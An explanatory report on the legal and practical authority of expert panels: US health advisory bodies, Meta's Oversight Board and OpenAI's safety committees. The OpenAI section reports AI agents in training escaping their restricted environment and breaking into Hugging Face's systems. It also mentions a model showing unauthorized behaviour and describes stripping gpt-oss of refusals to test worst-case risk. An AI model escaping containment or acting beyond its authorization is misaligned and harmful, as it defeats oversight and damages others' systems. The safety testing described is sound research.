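The argument rests on the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution. A person who exercises significant authority under federal law is an "officer", and the most senior, called principal officers, must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under the supervision of a Senate-confirmed official. People who only give advice are not officers. Congress therefore turned the Task Force's members into officers when it made their grades binding, but the director of an agency within the health department still chose them.

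The government first replied that the members were not officers. The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* reports that the government compared their grades to standards that private organizations write and regulators incorporate into binding rules. The government lost and dropped the argument on appeal. In June 2023 the health secretary personally reappointed the members, and the government now argued that they were inferior officers whom the secretary supervised. The appeal court disagreed because it thought the secretary could not block a recommendation.

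On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the secretary controlled the Task Force in two ways.

The secretary can remove members at will, because the power to remove normally comes with the power to appoint and no statute limits it here. Before a grade becomes binding, the secretary can ask the members to reconsider it, replace any who refuse and ask the new members to withdraw it. Kavanaugh read the word "independent" to mean mainly that members should not act for the universities, hospitals and associations they come from, and he did not accept that it protected them from dismissal.

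The secretary can also review a recommendation directly and stop it from taking effect. No statute expressly grants this power. The majority derived it from the secretary's general authority over the Public Health Service and power to make rules under the Affordable Care Act, which requires coverage only for grades that are "in effect". The secretary does not have to review every grade, as long as the power to do so exists.

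Braidwood also objected that the secretary could not order the Task Force to give a service an A or B grade. The majority thought this mattered less, because the Task Force places no duty on insurers when it declines to recommend a service. The majority added that a secretary could sometimes get the desired grade by replacing members.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch. He would have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Congress had given the secretary the power to appoint the members. If he had to answer, he would say it had not. The statute lets the agency director "convene" the Task Force, which Thomas read as calling a meeting. The majority read it to include choosing the members, and relied on a 1966 reorganization plan as transferring that power to the secretary. Thomas thought the president had to nominate the members and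 the Senate confirm them. He believed Congress had wanted the Task Force to answer directly to the president, and that the majority had put it under the secretary instead.

Thomas's reading of "convene" seems more natural, but his remedy would have burdened a panel of volunteers by requiring a Senate vote on each member. Under either opinion, experts appointed by a department could bind insurers only if a superior could stop them. The Task Force's grades remained binding only because a politically accountable official could override them.

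### Which effects follow from a vaccine vote

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has recommended vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, by Justice Department lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026), describes the usual procedure. Work groups study the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC's director adopts, modifies or rejects the result. Several laws then impose duties based on the recommendation, but not all of them refer to the director's decision.

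| Legal effect | What triggers it | Is there an adoption step? |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers must cover a vaccine at no cost | A committee recommendation that is "in effect" | Yes, a regulation requires the CDC director to adopt it first |
| Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, must cover a vaccine | A committee recommendation | None in the statute |
| Veterans' health benefits include a vaccine | The adult schedule that the committee establishes | None in the statute |
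| The government buys a vaccine for low-income children | A list that the committee sets by a separate vote | None in the statute |
| A federal program compensates people whom a vaccine injures | A CDC recommendation for routine use in children or pregnant women, plus a federal excise tax on the vaccine | Yes, because the CDC makes the recommendation |

The CDC vaccine committee's vote on vaccines for low-income children comes closest to a binding decision by the committee itself. In practice, the CDC has published a single schedule based on the committee's advice, so the differences in legal force have seldom mattered. When doctors' organizations sued the government in 2025, both sides agreed that a recommendation changes coverage only after the CDC director adopts it.

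In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled that the CDC director probably could not change the schedule without the committee. He reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to name the committee in one statute after another if the CDC could ignore it. The CDC must at least consider the committee's recommendation before changing the schedule, but Murphy did not decide whether the director may then do something different.

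If his reading is right, the CDC director must consult the committee before creating a duty for insurers, and the committee's vaccine vote binds insurers only once the director adopts it.

### Replacing the members

On 27 May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting the agency's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of the committee's members, and two days later he announced the first replacements. Choosing members had previously taken about two years, with an open call for candidates and a review of their qualifications.

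The new committee soon voted for changes to the schedule. In June it recommended against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it moved Covid vaccines from routine use to shared decision-making, in which a doctor and patient discuss each case instead of vaccinating by default. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same with hepatitis B vaccines for babies whose mothers had tested negative. That ended what the Say Ahhh! Health Policy Blog's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) calls a long-standing recommendation of a dose for every newborn.

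The CDC adopted all three changes. A study of adoption rates would count them as expert advice that the government followed, even though the government had just chosen the experts. A vaccine under shared decision-making still has a recommendation, so these votes did not cancel insurance coverage outright. But doctors had to spend more time counseling patients, often without pay, and Murphy relied on this burden when he found that the new schedule was harming doctors.

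The CDC then changed the schedule without the committee. In a memo of 5 January 2026, it cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 and limited some to high-risk groups. The CDC's acting director relied on advice from the heads of three other health agencies and on comparisons with countries such as Denmark and Japan. President Trump had ordered the comparison a month earlier.

### The court rulings of 2026

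Murphy's order of 16 March suspended the January memo, the three votes and the appointments of 13 of the committee's 15 members. It was a preliminary order, based on his finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

Judge Murphy found the January memo unlawful because the CDC had bypassed the committee and given no reason except the president's instruction. The government had argued that courts could not review such recommendations at all, and when Murphy asked, its lawyer said this would cover a recommendation to get a shot that causes measles.

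He based his ruling on the members on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to keep their advisory panels fairly balanced. The committee's charter also calls for expertise in vaccines or immunization. Murphy wrote that, on the most generous view, only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended some qualified members too, because he thought the whole selection process was tainted. Suspending the appointments also undid the three votes, and he did not rule on the separate objections to those votes.

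Murphy did not suspend Kennedy's directive of May 2025. The directive may not have been a final decision that a court could review, and the CDC's later changes to the schedule may have made the challenge moot. Murphy did not decide which was the case.

The government appealed only the block on the appointments, accepting for now the loss of the memo and the votes. Woodward and Zorn argue that the committee's votes bind nobody until the director adopts them, so a court should review the director's decision and leave the choice of members to the secretary. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the appeal court's chief judge, David Barron, criticized Murphy's order at a hearing on 6 October for not explaining why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

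The order left the committee without enough members to vote. The committee had not met between March and the October hearing, and had canceled two meetings. The earlier schedule remained in force, but nobody could add a vaccine to it because the law requires the committee to vote first. In September, the FDA had recently approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's recommendations were at a halt (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*).

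### Does political control make expert rulings lawful or empty?

The Supreme Court majority reasoned that an expert panel may bind others because it is under political control. The members judge the evidence, a Senate-confirmed official can stop them, and voters can hold the president responsible for that official. This is a good argument, because the Task Force's grades cost insurers and employers money and voters did not choose its members. Kennedy's supporters could defend him with the same argument, since an elected president had put him in charge of the department.

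The immunization committee's history supports the opposite reading. Kavanaugh described how a secretary could replace members and ask the new ones to withdraw a recommendation. Kennedy had dismissed the whole immunization committee 18 days before the ruling. The new members gave him advice closer to his own views, and it carried the same legal force that Congress had given the old committee's advice.

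The power to override a panel is enough to keep somebody accountable, because a secretary who blocks a recommendation has to do so openly, against the advice of named experts, and the public can see who decided. If the secretary can also replace members at will, the panel's judgment can become meaningless, because the secretary can get the same result by appointing new experts and present it as their opinion.

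The Constitution does not seem to require that a superior be able both to review inferior officers' decisions and to remove them at will. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that patent judges were inferior officers once a superior could review their decisions, even though that superior could remove them only for good cause. Congress has given the same protection from dismissal to members of some ethics boards in the health department, but not to members of the US Preventive Services Task Force.

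The Task Force is also more exposed to packing than the immunization committee in one respect, because Congress exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law Murphy relied on in the ruling about balance. A secretary who packed the Task Force would still have to appoint people with "appropriate expertise", but opponents could not use the balance argument that succeeded in Massachusetts.

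### A federal panel on model release

If Congress created a federal panel that could forbid a company from publishing a model's weights, its members would almost certainly be officers of the United States. The president would have to nominate them and the Senate confirm them, unless a Senate-confirmed superior had real control over their work. No court has considered such a panel. A law requiring permission to publish weights would also face a free-speech challenge.

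Deciding which of a release panel's decisions a superior could override would be harder than it was for the Task Force. The majority worried less about decisions not to recommend a service because they leave insurers free. A release panel would restrict a company by refusing a release, so the superior would probably need some control over refusals. Yet for a release that nobody can reverse, the safer rule is the one for research on people, under which officials can overrule an approval but not a refusal. A federal panel under that rule might have to consist of Senate-confirmed members. The majority left open whether the power to dismiss members would be enough control on its own, and an official could use that power to replace a panel that had refused a release.

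An official's override should at least be public, with reasons, and should take effect only after a delay long enough for a court to review it. Murphy could still restore the earlier vaccine schedule ten weeks after the January memo, but a court could not recall model weights ten weeks after a company had published them.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the panel cannot meet. If a model counted as approved when the panel did not act, an official could allow every release by leaving seats empty. If the panel had to approve each release, empty seats would stop them all. That is the safer default, but it would give officials who dislike open weights an easy way to block them.

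None of these requirements applies to a panel that a company creates by private contract, because the panel's members do not exercise federal power. The company can agree not to override the panel or dismiss its members, and the contract then determines how binding the panel's rulings are.

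## Meta's Oversight Board, which binds on posts and advises on policy

In 2019, Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, promised to obey an independent panel, the Oversight Board, whenever it rules on a particular post, and to reply publicly whenever it recommends a change to the company's rules. The same members therefore have binding authority over individual posts and advisory authority over the policies that Meta applies to billions of posts.

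### How the Board works

Lawfare traces the idea for the Board to April 2018, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg spoke of "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook, now Meta. Users were angry that the company left up hate speech and took down legitimate political speech. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and had 21 members at the end of 2025. Its co-chairs that year included Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Danish prime minister.

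Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) lists the Board's powers, and the current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) set its procedure. Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals before applying, and the Board chooses which cases to hear. Five members, whose names stay secret, decide each ordinary case, normally within 90 days of the Board announcing it. The other members see the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

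| What the Board issues | Who starts it | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling on a post | A user or Meta applies, and the Board decides whether to take the case | Carry it out within seven days, unless that could break the law |
| A recommendation attached to a ruling | The Board | Reply publicly within 60 days |
| A policy advisory opinion | Meta asks, and the Board decides whether to accept | Reply publicly within 60 days |

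For recommendations, this amounts to comply or explain. Meta has no duty to consult the Board before it changes a policy.

The exception for illegal orders is narrow, but Meta decides when it applies. The company's lawyers check every order to restore a post or leave it up, and they can block the post where the law requires it. Neither the charter nor the bylaws set a penalty for refusing a ruling. By the Board's account, Meta has never broken its promise to follow the rulings.

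A ruling can also apply to copies of the post. The bylaws require Meta to look for identical content "with parallel context" and to treat it the same way if Meta determines that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so. If one user shares a photograph to condemn an attack and another shares it to celebrate the attack, the contexts presumably aren't parallel. Meta decides both whether a copy qualifies and whether acting on it is feasible, so the company controls how widely a ruling applies.

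Copies matter because Meta already uses software to apply one decision to many posts. When human reviewers find that an image breaks the rules, Meta adds it to a bank, and software can then remove the image wherever it appears. In a 2022 case, reviewers had wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. The Board's ruling restored the cartoon, and the Board also recommended a way to address the cause of the mistaken removals. Meta then built a system to detect when a banked image is causing many of them.

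The Board cannot review large parts of Meta's business. Its bylaws exclude private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace listings, spam and decisions about intellectual property until Meta chooses to include them.

### How much of the advice Meta follows

Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). In its five-year report of December 2025, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta "has implemented" 75% of the Board's 300-odd recommendations. That looks similar to the reactor committee's 85%, but the Board seems to have counted more generously.

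The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), published four months earlier, gives a figure of 74%, which counts recommendations that Meta has implemented, is implementing or describes as work it already does. The five-year report probably uses the same count. If so, its 75% includes unfinished work and recommendations that led to no change.

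Meta's labels are loose too. In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, "implementing in part" means that the company agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, related work. "Complete" covers both full and partial implementation. The same table lists 21 recommendations that Meta answered between January and early June 2026. Meta promised to carry out four in full and nine in part, was still assessing three, said it already did four, and refused one. The adoption rate for those months could be from 19% to 81%, depending on which replies count as adoption.

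The Board sets a test for completing some recommendations, and Meta has marked such recommendations complete without meeting it. In 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook, and offered a replacement. The Board wanted Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the new tool within three weeks of applying, and asked for a list showing how long each had waited. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, but described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers found the new tool adequate. Meta marked that recommendation complete too, citing its continuing conversations with users.

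The Board applies a stricter standard in its own tracker. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* sets out seven categories and counts a change as demonstrated only if published information confirms it. A separate category covers changes that Meta reports without publishing evidence. Another covers recommendations that Meta "omitted, declined or reframed", because in some early replies the company answered a related question instead of the one the Board had asked. The headline figure does not show these distinctions. The Board has an interest in a high figure, which is its best argument that the arrangement works.

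Meta can implement a recommendation and still leave out much of it, as its election monitoring shows. In 2023, after reviewing Meta's handling of the Brazilian election, the Board asked the company to create a framework for measuring its election efforts and to report on them publicly. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had built a framework with eight "pillars". In October 2026, the company wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. The Oversight Board (2026) then complained that Meta still had no public metrics for judging the success of its election work.

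Some of the Board's advice has changed what users experience. Meta now tells people which rule their post allegedly broke, labels AI-generated images, and lets first-time offenders avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson. The effects of such changes are harder to measure. The Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", was 19.5% higher after Meta stopped removing it so readily. But the team compared two periods of several months, and the word is common in reports of war, so events could explain part of the rise.

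### Five years of divided authority

The Board's binding and advisory powers produced different results in its first batch of cases. In January 2021 the Board ordered Facebook to restore a post about a supposed COVID-19 cure. In *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, Bickert (2021), the company's head of content policy, confirmed that Facebook had restored the posts as ordered but defended its approach to misinformation in a pandemic. A month later Facebook (2021) rejected the Board's advice to enforce its misinformation rules less strictly, so the policy that had removed the post stayed in place.

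#### Donald Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and later referred the suspension to the Board. On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, since the company's rules contained no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Fortune (2021) reported that both the company and the Board called such rulings binding.

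Facebook settled on a two-year suspension and let Trump return in early 2023. The ruling had forced the company to decide on a penalty and give reasons, but the choice of penalty was still Facebook's. The Board also lacked some of the information it wanted, because Facebook declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. The bylaws permit such refusals, for instance when Meta judges that the Board does not reasonably need the information.

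The advice attached to the ruling had a longer-lasting effect than the ruling itself. The Board had recommended that Meta develop a policy for crises, and in August 2022 Meta adopted a protocol that sets out when it will step up moderation during wars, unrest and disasters.

#### Hun Sen's video

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta considered the speech newsworthy and left the video up. In June the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts, arguing that a suspension would be inconsistent with its policies.

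By then the video was nearly six months old, and most of its audience had presumably seen it. The suspension would have affected what Hun Sen could post during a national election the following month, and it would have been far more costly for Meta, which operates in Cambodia. The Board's decision was binding only on the video's removal, the less important of the two measures.

#### Cross-check

Cross-check is a program that gives posts from prominent accounts extra review before Meta removes them. A whistleblower exposed it in 2021, and Meta asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion. The Board found that harmful posts from these accounts could stay up for days, and sometimes months, while they waited for review. It made 32 recommendations, none of which bound the company.

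Meta changed how it selects and audits the accounts on the list, and reduced the delays. It reported that resolution time fell by 96% for 90% of the tasks in its review queues between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. This is Meta's own figure and it leaves out a tenth of the tasks, possibly the slowest, but it is still a large change for advice to produce. In October 2026 the Board was asking why the No Kings accounts were not on the list, so it remains unsettled which accounts deserve the extra review.

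#### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. The charter did not require Meta to consult the Board, and Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* reports that Meta did not.

The Board could respond only through later cases. That spring it used them to recommend that Meta study how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people and people outside the West, and report to the Board every six months. In June 2026, a year after its first reply, Meta still listed these recommendations in its table as "assessing feasibility."

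Meta replaced fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which approved users add context to posts and a note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta asked the Board about taking the program abroad, but only about which countries to leave out and how to weigh the reasons, not whether notes should replace fact-checkers (*Community Notes PAO*, 2025). Engadget headlined its report *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in* "(a little)".

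In March 2026 the Board went beyond the question, warning that notes could do harm in repressive countries, during some elections and in conflicts, and stressing that they should not replace fact-checking. It asked Meta to submit, every six months, its criteria for choosing countries. Meta replied 71 days later, past its 60-day limit, and committed to implementing the advice "in part".

In September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua, before the Oversight Board (2026) had received the first report on the criteria. A network of fact-checking organizations accused Meta of disregarding the Board's advice, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. The accusation is slightly overstated, because users cannot see the notes during the test and the Board credited Meta with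 testing cautiously before expanding. But Meta has said it expects to move away from fact-checkers if the test goes well, and the Board cannot stop it from doing so.

### Does the power to bind give the advice its weight?

Meta may have given the Board binding power only over decisions it could lose without much harm. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta had admitted its mistake before the Board ruled. Obeying the other 34 meant restoring or deleting a few dozen posts. Meta made the January 2025 changes on its own, and they affected far more speech than all of the Board's rulings combined.

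The opposing argument is that the rulings make the advice hard to ignore. A case lets the Board raise a policy that Meta would never have asked about, gives it a right to request information, and ends in a public judgment on something the company did. During protests in Iran in 2022, Meta removed a post with a slogan that can mean either "death to" or "down with" the country's supreme leader. The Board ordered Meta to restore it, reasoning that protesters were using the phrase as political rhetoric. Meta then allowed the slogan generally while the protests lasted, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the accounts the Board measured.

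The disputes do not settle whether a binding ruling makes Meta more likely to follow the Board's advice. Meta largely acted on the cross-check opinion, which came with no ruling, and refused the advice to suspend Hun Sen, which came with one, so a ruling is neither necessary nor sufficient. Publicity and political risk probably explain both results better. The press had already embarrassed Meta over cross-check, whereas suspending a head of government would have made a powerful enemy. Comparing how often Meta adopts advice with and without a ruling would be a fairer test, though an imperfect one because Meta chooses the subjects of the advisory opinions.

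The Board's binding power seems most useful for keeping it in existence and in the news. Twitter had an advisory council on safety, and its new management dissolved it by email in December 2022. Meta could not have done that to the Oversight Board without breaking public commitments. The rulings also let the Board set much of its own agenda, a freedom the reactor committee has spent decades trying to protect for itself. But neither the rulings nor the advice has stopped Meta from making a change that matters enough to it, as in January 2025.

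The boundary between the Board's binding and advisory powers can move. Meta agreed to let the Board review decisions that remove or restrict whole accounts, and in June 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on an account that Meta had disabled. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board raised "serious questions" about due process. This extension of the binding power matters to users because losing an account can mean losing years of photographs or a business. It might not have helped in Hun Sen's case, because Meta had chosen to leave his account alone.

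### Who pays, who appoints and who can change the rules

Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot take back money already given. It initially put in $130 million. In 2024 it added $30 million, meant to cover the Board's work through 2027, and the Board cut its budget the same year. The bylaws let Meta consider the trust's reports on the Board's performance when it decides on future funding. A single unwelcome ruling therefore carries no financial risk, but the members know that Meta will decide whether the Board continues.

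The Board's members are better protected than those of the US health panels. A committee of the Board proposes new members, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees, who manage the Board's company, appoint them. The trustees can dismiss a member only for breaching the code of conduct, not for a decision about content. Meta could not replace the whole Board at once, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with the immunization committee.

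Meta chooses the trustees. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights finds Facebook Oversight Board bylaws reflect improved remedy* reports that Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies, objected early on that this left a risk of bias. Later appointments go through the Board first, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

The rules on amendment are the strongest part of the design. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Meta can rewrite its own commitments in the bylaws after consulting and with the managers' consent, but it needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Board to remove a power the Board already has. Meta can therefore refuse to expand the Board's authority but cannot easily reduce it by amendment, though letting the Board's funding run out would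 be simpler.

### Where a private panel gets its legitimacy

Nobody elected the Board, and most of the people whose posts it rules on have never heard of it. Its case for why they should accept its rulings rests on fair procedure and expertise. It publishes its reasons and its dissents, has received more than 11,000 public comments, and judges Meta's rules against international human rights law. States wrote that law to govern their own conduct, and the Board concedes that applying it to a company takes "interpretation and imagination".

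In *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, Chu (2026) finds that limited independence, selective use of human rights law and narrow jurisdiction weaken the Board. Chu thinks the European Union's Digital Services Act offers a stronger foundation. Under that law, national regulators certify independent bodies to which users can take disputes with platforms. The regulators check these bodies' independence, which nobody outside Meta's arrangement does for the Board. But the law does not let the bodies impose a binding settlement, so they have less legal force than the Board despite their better public mandate. Chu also thinks they could learn from the Board's published reasoning and its recommendations on whole systems.

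A private panel has one advantage over a public one when the subject is speech. A government body that ordered posts up or down would look like a censor, and in the United States it would probably be unconstitutional. The Board can make such rulings because Meta consented to them, and that consent also explains the Board's limits. Other companies have not followed Meta's example, although the Board urged them to in December 2025 in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* and has offered to work with them, including on generative AI.

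Accountability is uneven because Meta must publicly explain why it rejects advice, but when it obeys a ruling it can say the Board made the decision. This is tolerable for a single post, because Meta can remove a restored post again if the post breaks the law, and the Board can change its approach in the next case.

Meta has published the weights of its Llama AI models, and the charter gave the Board no part in that decision. The Board's procedure would not suit such decisions because the Board rules after the company has acted, often months later. An AI developer that adopted the same division between binding rulings and advice would need its panel to rule on each release beforehand, but could treat the panel's views on general policy as advisory.

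## Committees inside and around AI developers

OpenAI has a board committee that can block a model's release, a power Meta's Oversight Board lacks. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made that power a condition of letting the company restructure, and the committee's chair has since testified to using it. Outside experts have much less power. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked such experts how to test the models but not whether to release them.

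### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own rules for severe risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the capability level it calls High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, it promises safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model and its safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to release. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI (2025) wrote in a statement for an AI summit in Paris that the committee can delay a release "until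 safety concerns are resolved".

The Safety Advisory Group has advisory authority, and leadership can overrule it in either direction. The board committee can impose a hold with no fixed end, which would amount to a refusal if the committee were never satisfied.

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, whose concerns range from models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The advisory group is closer to the people who build the models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* names Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year OpenAI veteran, as its chair and reports that the group's leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI also lists Agarwal among the contributors to gpt-oss. Members with that background know the models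 well, but they work for the executives they advise.

### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI, whose business a nonprofit controlled, turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose but can still make money for its shareholders. The two attorneys general, their states' chief legal officers, allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, has published a point-by-point account of them. Four of the terms bear directly on releases:

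- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

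The agreements make the committee harder to abolish. In February 2025 its power rested on OpenAI's own statement, which the company could have revised. To weaken the committee now, OpenAI would have to break a commitment to two officials with legal powers over the company.

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. The members are also less independent than the terms suggest, because everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit.

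The members of OpenAI's committee work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. The US reactor committee is also part-time, but it spends most of its budget on staff. Without staff, OpenAI's members presumably depend on the company for most of what they know about a model.

OpenAI's written rules do not fully reflect the agreements. As of September 2026, the company had last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's right to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts' views and will present major changes to the framework to the committee "for oversight". Neither phrase commits the company to follow the advice it receives.

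### Has the committee stopped anything?

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomed this testimony but noted that the public still did not know when or why the committee had acted.

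OpenAI has announced several delays itself. On 7 August 2026 it said it would slow development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House. Later that month the company disclosed a two-week pause in training, which Fortune covered in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

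On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. Kolter had testified four months earlier, so neither of his two formal requests can have concerned these decisions.

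The training pause followed a serious failure between May and July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

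The agreements let the committee oversee development as well as release, but part-time directors who mainly see finished models would have had little chance of noticing the problem in June. The company's internal expertise may have changed too. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, states that in August OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

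### The panel for declaring artificial general intelligence

Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the rights of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration.

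The panel's finding would decide a commercial question and would not affect whether OpenAI could release a model. The companies had good reason to want an outsider's ruling, because each had a lot at stake and neither could rely on the other to judge fairly. People whom a dangerous release might harm have no contract with OpenAI and cannot bargain for a similar panel. The attorneys general did some of that bargaining for them but left the power to stop a release with a committee of OpenAI's own directors.

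### The outside review of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to publish an open-weight model in the summer of 2025. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The company published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Nothing public shows whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the delay.

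#### Testing the worst case

OpenAI's researchers tried to do what a well-equipped attacker might do after downloading the larger model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. For biology, they taught it to search the web better and to find errors that another model had deliberately put into laboratory procedures. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

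The biology version scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on one internal test and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at fixing faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so it concluded that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss would also fall below it.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available. They had not given the other models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

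Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense when an attacker can choose among them, but the standard falls every time a developer publishes a model. OpenAI added the Moonshot and Alibaba models to its comparison when they came out during its testing. Each company could truthfully find that its own release made little difference, even if the releases together made a large one. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound.

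#### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session with its authors. The first results they saw came from o4-mini, a closed model.

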